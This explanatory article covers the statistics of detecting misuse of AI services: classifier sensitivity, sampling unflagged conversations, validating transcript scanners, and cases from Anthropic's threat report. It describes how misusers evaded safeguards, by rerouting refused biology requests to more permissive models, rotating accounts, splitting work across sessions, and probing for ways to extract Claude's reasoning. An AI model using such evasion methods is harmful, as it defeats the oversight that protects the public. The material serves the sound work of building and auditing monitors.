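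The 200 random reviews can reveal a large failure of the classifier. If 2% of all conversations contained a kind of misuse that it never flags, the reviewers would have a 98% chance of finding an example. But they cannot tell whether the classifier misses 20 bad conversations or 200. They would probably not notice even if it stopped flagging any of the 100 bad conversations, because their chance of finding one would still be only 2%. The people reading flagged conversations would notice sooner, because they would find almost no bad ones instead of about six a month.

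The company could improve its chances by reviewing unflagged conversations that scored just below the threshold. If 15 of the 20 missed conversations are among the 40,000 with the next-highest scores, reviewing 200 of those gives a 7% chance of finding at least one, compared with 0.4% for 200 drawn from all unflagged conversations. This does not help find misuse that the classifier scores as harmless.

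A stronger model can search far more conversations. Suppose it detects 90% of bad conversations, mistakes 1% of harmless ones for bad, and costs little enough to run on all 10,000 flagged conversations and 30,000 random unflagged ones. It passes about 170 of the first group and 300 of the second to human reviewers, which uses less than half their review budget. They find 72 bad conversations instead of eight. If none of the 300 is bad, the upper limit on missed bad conversations is about 110.

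That limit depends on the 90% figure. If the stronger model tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier and recognizes only 30% of the bad conversations the classifier missed, the limit is 330.

### Measuring what a scanner misses

A transcript scanner is a program that looks for a pattern in the record of a conversation or a model run. Many scanners are language models with written instructions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such scanners detect benchmark flaws in transcripts of AI agents attempting the tasks. The sampling problem is the same for misuse.

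The scanners looked for four flaws: an answer the agent could find without doing the task, a broken tool, an answer that was easy to guess, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each transcript from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed examples, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts have a flaw, finding 100 at random means reading about 1,000. In the example of the million conversations, finding 100 would mean reading all of them. They therefore aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. After 742 checks across the four flaws, they had confirmed 62 examples of one flaw and at most 20 of each of the other three. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

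| Flaw | Confirmed examples | Examples flagged | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 62 | 52 (84%) | 70% | 58–84% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 14 (70%) | 25% | 13–51% |
| Answer easy to guess | 19 | 18 (95%) | 93% | 80–100% |
| Broken tool | 10 | 9 (90%) | 74% | 42–100% |

The estimates are lower than the simple percentages because the researchers checked a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, and reweighted the results to correct for this. For unclear formats, reweighting lowers the estimated sensitivity from 70% to 25%. A team that checked only flagged transcripts would not have seen any of the misses.

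None of these scanners performed as well as the classifier in the example. GPT-5.4's false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 16%, and even 3% would mean 30,000 false flags in a million conversations. Combining the two models reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For available answers, counting a flag from either model gave a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20%, while a rule that favoured agreement gave 39% and 4%. But the judgements were difficult, often depending on what a benchmark's designers had intended, and the researchers did not try to maximise performance. The scanners still found real flaws, including coding tasks where the agent could look up the official solution in the project's history.

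Researchers can plant examples when they have too few real positives, but planted examples may be easier to detect than real ones. While developing the scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct solution. The agents often did the task honestly anyway, so there was little for a scanner to detect. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the solution, the scanners almost always detected it, but agents seldom reveal this in real cases. The researchers left planted examples out of the final test.

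*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends reading some transcripts, chosen randomly or strategically, before building a scanner. A strategic selection might include transcripts of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The paper also advises oversampling rare but important categories. For example, if 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis, a random sample of 100 would include only about five. It warns that this kind of exploration is not rigorous evidence by itself.

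Reading transcripts can show what a scanner misses. In the guidance's example, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases where a model had refused a task, but people reading the transcripts found clear refusals that used none of these words.

Dubois and colleagues recommend validating a finished scanner on a stratified sample that includes transcripts it did not flag. Ideally, the people labelling the transcripts should not know the scanner's results. In the final test of the benchmark scanners, the human graders could see the scanners' output. This may have biased their labels toward the scanners' grades and made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

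### Company reports on misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. It describes how the company discovered each of nine influence operations. Anthropic found five through internal investigations and two through what it calls internal detections. It found the other two after outside tips, one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI.

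Four of the six weapons cases also came from internal investigations, while no signal is given for most of the cyber cases. A classifier flag may have prompted some of the investigations, so these labels do not show how much the classifiers contributed. The two tips suggest that Anthropic's own search had missed those operations until someone else pointed to them.

The report gives neither results from a random sample nor an estimate of how common misuse is. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The closest thing to a systematic count comes from a review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, which found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The review targeted one high-risk group, and Anthropic does not say how many accounts or conversations it covered.

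The number of cases in such a report cannot measure prevalence, because it also depends on how hard the company looks, what its systems can recognize and which cases it publishes. In the example, reviewing 2,000 flagged conversations instead of 1,000 would raise the number of cases found from eight to 16, even if misuse stayed the same. If misuse doubled while the classifier's sensitivity halved, reviewing 1,000 flagged conversations would still turn up eight cases.

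Cases also vary enormously in size, although each counts once. In one, a single person produced batches of 50 tweets about Kenyan politics. Another involved more than 151 million exchanges, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba and says helped to train Alibaba's own models.

### Conversations, accounts and operations

Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. Anthropic describes weapons developers in Yemen who split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A buyer for Russian defence customers sent requests for price quotes and supplier lists, each of which looked ordinary.

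In another case, an app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps. These personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role-play instructions, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving users for money. Reading one conversation can have a test sensitivity close to zero for this kind of misuse, however careful the reader.

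Grouping conversations by account can turn weak signals into strong ones. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of a malicious account's conversations and 1% of an innocent account's. A single flagged conversation is only five times as likely to come from the malicious account as from the innocent one. But over 100 conversations, the malicious account has a 56% chance of getting at least five flags, while the innocent one has a 0.3% chance, which makes five or more flags about 160 times as likely for the malicious account. This calculation assumes that flags are independent, which they may not be, since a novelist writing about a poisoner could get five false flags for the same reason.

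Offenders can weaken this method by using more accounts. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake news with Claude rotated through 29 accounts. If he had spread 100 conversations evenly across them, each account would have had three or four, too few to collect five flags. But his program always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and such a regular pattern can help link accounts. Anthropic says it has built detections around the operation's behaviour.

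The opposite problem arises when many people share an account. Anthropic found a reseller using one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, including one who was drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses. Five flags on such an account could come from five different people.

A review's findings also depend on how bad conversations are spread across accounts. If the 80 flagged bad conversations in the example come from four accounts with 20 each, 1,000 reviews have an 88% chance of exposing each account, and investigators can then read that account's other conversations. If they come from 80 accounts with one each, the chance for each account is 10%.

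The company also has to decide which rate to measure. A random sample of conversations can estimate the share of conversations that are bad. A company that wants to know what share of accounts misuse its service should sample accounts instead, because each randomly chosen conversation is 1,000 times as likely to come from an account with 1,000 conversations as from an account with one.

### Privacy and missing conversations

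Random review intrudes on more innocent people for each bad conversation it finds. In the example, reviewers read 125 flagged conversations to find a bad one, but would have to read about 50,000 unflagged ones. If a stronger model reads the random sample first, human reviewers see only the conversations it passes on, about 1% of the sample, although the company still processes the rest.

Providers cannot later review conversations covered by a zero-data-retention arrangement, because they do not keep the content. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its users were asking. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

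Conversations the company did not keep have an inclusion probability of zero, so reweighting cannot correct for their absence. Suppose the service in the example keeps no record of 100,000 conversations, including 60 of the 100 bad ones. The other 900,000 contain 40 bad conversations, a rate of about 0.004% instead of 0.01%. Even if the company read every conversation it kept, it would underestimate the overall rate by more than half.

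A classifier that runs during the conversation could block some requests even if nobody stores them. But it would have to recognize the misuse immediately, and investigators could not search earlier requests for a pattern. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention, along with checks on who the users are and where they work.

### When the traffic changes

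A classifier's error rates describe the conversations on which its developers tested it, and those rates can change when the format does. Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners without any transcripts in which an agent exchanges several messages with a user. When their test included customer-service conversations of this kind, GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary replies for leaked answers. It gave the highest grade to one conversation in which a human grader saw no flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions, graded that conversation correctly.

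The scanners also flagged almost every transcript from a hacking benchmark for giving the agent access to answers, probably because hacking tasks involve looking for hidden information. Such false positives take reviewers' time away from real cases. If the false-positive rate in the million-conversation example rose from 1% to 5%, the classifier would flag about 50,000 conversations, and reviewing 1,000 of them would find 1.6 bad ones on average instead of 8.

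Changing the model behind a scanner can have a similar effect. The two models' grades for broken tools had an agreement score of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend revalidating the whole scanner whenever its model changes.

Misusers also change what they send in response to blocks. The developers of the platform in the chikungunya case added a feature that sent biology requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. This rerouting would reduce flags at Anthropic without reducing the research. In another case, an AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab learned which techniques worked and used them in a larger campaign.

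Anthropic says that its biology classifiers robustly block the content they were designed to restrict, but it does not publish their error rates or how they change over time. In its two toxin cases, the classifier let most of the work through by design. It is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these researchers were designing new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Testing the classifier's sensitivity to known weapons would not measure this kind of risk.

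Even a large fall in sensitivity can be hard to notice. If the classifier in the example began to catch 40 of the 100 bad conversations instead of 80, the 800 monthly reviews of flagged conversations would find 3.2 on average instead of 6.4. But they would also find three or fewer in about 12% of months when the classifier was still catching 80. Over six months, the expected total would fall from 38 to 19, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance, but misuse could instead have halved or moved to another company's model. The 1,200 random reviews of unflagged conversations over the same six months would be unlikely to settle the question, because they would have only a 7% chance of finding any of the conversations that the classifier now missed.
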